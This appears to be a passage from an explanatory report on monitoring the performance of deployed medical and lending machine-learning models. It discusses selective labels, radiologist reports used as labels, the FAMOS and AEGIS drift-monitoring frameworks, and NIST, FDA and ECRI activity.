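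*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses adjusting for each patient's chance of treatment. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave 20 untreated for reasons unrelated to their risk. If 10 of the 20 deteriorate, counting each of them five times gives 50, the number who would have deteriorated if nobody had been treated. But if doctors had left the healthiest-looking patients untreated, perhaps only four would deteriorate, and the estimate would be 20. The adjustment therefore depends on the records containing whatever the doctors noticed when deciding whom to treat.

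Before making such adjustments, a hospital could check whether it needs them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether acting on predictions changes outcomes at all and describes how to repeat it as part of monitoring.

A labelled audit of diagnoses avoids the problem, because treatment given after an X-ray can't change whether the patient had pneumonia at the time.

### Refused applicants and changing records

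Decisions based on a model can also prevent outcomes from appearing at all, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay. The model was right about 95% of the approved applicants, but nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid. Its accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 57%, if all 400 would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have, and waiting longer doesn't narrow that range.

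A lender could partly fill the gap in its repayment data by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would lose money on some of the loans and still have to wait for the results. A hospital has a similar gap if it biopsies only the patients a model flags, because cancers among the other patients enter the records only if someone finds them later. To audit the model, radiologists can reread a random sample of the images it cleared, although they may miss cancers that a biopsy would have found.

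The meaning of a recorded outcome can change too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists standards of care, measurements and the way hospitals register data among things that change over time. Suppose a hospital introduces a more sensitive blood test, and 20 more patients in every 1,000 receive a diagnosis. If the model had predicted that all 20 were free of the disease, its recorded accuracy falls by two percentage points, even though the patients and predictions haven't changed. The model still predicts the old test's diagnoses as well as it did before. To check whether the new test explains the drop, the hospital could run both tests on the same patients for a while.

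### The radiologist's report as a quick label

Radiology has an advantage over lending because a human expert usually reads every image anyway. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using these readings for monitoring. Where possible, software extracts the findings from the radiologist's final report, as it did at Trillium, and these findings serve as substitute labels for checking the model's answer.

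The statement warns that such labels may differ in strength from the labels in the original validation study. One weakness is that radiologists may have seen the model's answer before writing their reports. Suppose the model is right on 90% of films, and radiologists adopt one in five of its mistakes but are otherwise correct. The reports then agree with the model 92% of the time. If the model's accuracy falls to 85% and the radiologists, who now trust it more, adopt almost half of its mistakes, agreement is still 92%. A hospital could check for this influence by having a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

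Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for measurements that people can't easily reproduce in large numbers, or for risk scores, which need long-term outcomes. For models that hospitals can't check continuously, they suggest re-evaluation on a new set of local cases at least once a year. With yearly checks, a fall in performance at a random moment would go unnoticed for about six months on average. They also say that a new version of a model may need re-evaluation, because improvements reported by the manufacturer may not carry over to a particular hospital.

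Changes in scanners, protocols or patients can trigger an earlier re-evaluation, which is the alarm-then-audit approach. The statement gives a hypothetical example of a model that detects bleeding in the brain. Its pooled results decline, and a closer look shows that the decline came from one CT scanner and began after a software upgrade. The hospital would have needed both labels to see the decline and scanner data to find the cause.

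The societies want hospitals to have a plan for when monitoring detects a failure or a drift in performance. The plan would specify whom to notify, what to do, and how to operate the model while staff look for the cause. They don't require an automatic shutdown. For models that might one day work without a radiologist, they suggest checking random samples against a reliable diagnosis. They also expected continuous monitoring to be too expensive for most institutions to develop on their own.

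### Monitoring without labels at two NHS trusts

Label-free signals can be available much sooner than labelled outcomes. When Luis and colleagues tested the FAMOS platform on past X-rays at two British hospital trusts, results appeared on its dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived.

Besides embeddings, FAMOS monitored how often two commercial products reported each finding. It estimated the chance of a positive answer from the patient's age and sex, then used a cumulative-sum chart to look for a doubling or halving of the odds. For example, if the expected chance is 10%, doubling the odds makes it 18%. Each positive answer adds ln(0.18 / 0.10), or about 0.6, to the running total, and each negative answer subtracts about 0.1. FAMOS used simulations to set the alarm limit so that each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm.

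Four findings raised alarms. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two findings related to the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected. All four alarms may be due to chance. Each finding needs two charts, one for each direction, so two products with 20 findings each would need 80 charts, which would produce four false alarms on average. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

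Luis and colleagues also asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the products' answers in ten sessions over three months. Agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80% at one trust and did not rise at the other. The manufacturers did not update the products during the study, so better software can't explain the increase. Luis and colleagues note that readers may have learned when to rely on the products or may have become less critical, and that they can't tell which without correct answers.

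Every X-ray in the study already had a clinical report, which the readers did not see. Comparing the accepted answers with those reports would have shown, at least roughly, whether readers were accepting more mistakes. A small number of labels could have made the signal much more informative.

FAMOS alarms are meant to prompt a targeted review. The researchers did not test any corrective action and left the thresholds for escalating a problem to future work.

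### Separate decisions about the old and new model

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, specifies the response in more detail. It describes a framework for medical models that manufacturers retrain repeatedly. Each time, its rules determine whether to release the new candidate and, separately, whether the model already in use may be unsafe. These are the main rules from a demonstration with a sepsis model.

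| Result | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% | The candidate is not released |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference | People must validate the candidate |
| Conditional approval | Moderate drift in the inputs | Release with closer monitoring |
| Approve | All checks passed | Release |
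| Alarm | Extreme drift, or poor performance by the model in use | Investigate the model in use |

An alarm can accompany any of the four decisions. If the decision is "approve", the alarm strengthens the case for replacing the old model quickly. If it is "reject", the manufacturer has a model in use that may be unsafe and no acceptable replacement, and the framework calls for escalation to regulators. Afdideh and colleagues stress that the thresholds are illustrative and that a real product would need its own risk analysis.

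The demonstration shows why the framework needs labelled cases as well as drift scores. In one round, the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another hospital. The incoming data had a drift score of zero, but sensitivity on a fixed set of 4,067 labelled patients dropped from 72.3% to 70.2%, which triggered a clinical review. In another round, they corrupted the training data so badly that sensitivity fell to 43%, although AUROC was still 0.91.

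The drift score was also tested on a real difference between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but never high enough to cross the lower alarm threshold. With 200 patients it crossed the threshold 11% of the time, and with 500 every time. None of the 100 batches from the first hospital raised a false alarm at any size, although this result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. Smaller hospitals would need to lower the threshold or combine several batches. The score measures only covariate shift, one feature at a time.

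A second demonstration, on brain-tumour scans, used a weaker rule, which raised an alarm whenever a model did worse on the newest batch than the previous model had on the batch before. One alarm followed a fall from 0.748 to 0.745 in the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline of a tumour overlaps with an expert's. Scores varied so much between patients that, with about 200 patients per batch, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.03, ten times the size of this fall. Afdideh and colleagues describe the alarm as correct, but the fall is hard to distinguish from noise. Even if nothing ever changed, a rule like this would raise an alarm after about half of all batches.

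AEGIS also assumes that experts have reliably labelled each new batch. They can label scans soon after the images arrive, but if a model predicts events a year ahead, its labels would still take a year to arrive.

### What US agencies ask for

For the NIST report of March 2026, Rao and colleagues collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Workshop participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report documents these gaps for others to fill and doesn't prescribe a response to an alarm or set other requirements. It also notes that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, which is a reason to prefer audits of a few hundred cases to continuous labelling.

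The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has concentrated on planned changes to models. According to Afdideh and colleagues, guidance completed in August 2025 lets a manufacturer specify in advance which changes it may make to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, changes within the plan's limits need no new application. The guidance is not binding, and it does not specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, or at what level.

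The FDA's database of adverse events doesn't fill this gap. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that covariate shift and concept drift don't count as adverse events. A hospital can report that a device missed one patient's cancer, but it has no single event to report when accuracy falls slowly across thousands of patients.

Staff may not notice individual errors either. In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that tests medical devices, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had (ECRI, 2026). The sample is small, but the results suggest that voluntary reports would miss many errors.

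On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices they use, post the results on public dashboards, and test selected devices in its own laboratory. The results could help a hospital tell whether a decline in performance is local or affects every user of a device. ECRI still has to define the performance measures, and the announcement does not require hospitals or manufacturers to do anything when performance falls.

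The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs, and finding out why its performance varies. Another US agency, ARPA-H, is funding tools to detect when a clinical model no longer matches its training data and correct the model automatically. As with the mammography scores, automatic correction would be risky if the patients had changed instead of the equipment.

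For now, hospitals have to decide for themselves how to respond to an alarm. In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged them to decide how they will detect failures and who has authority to take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).
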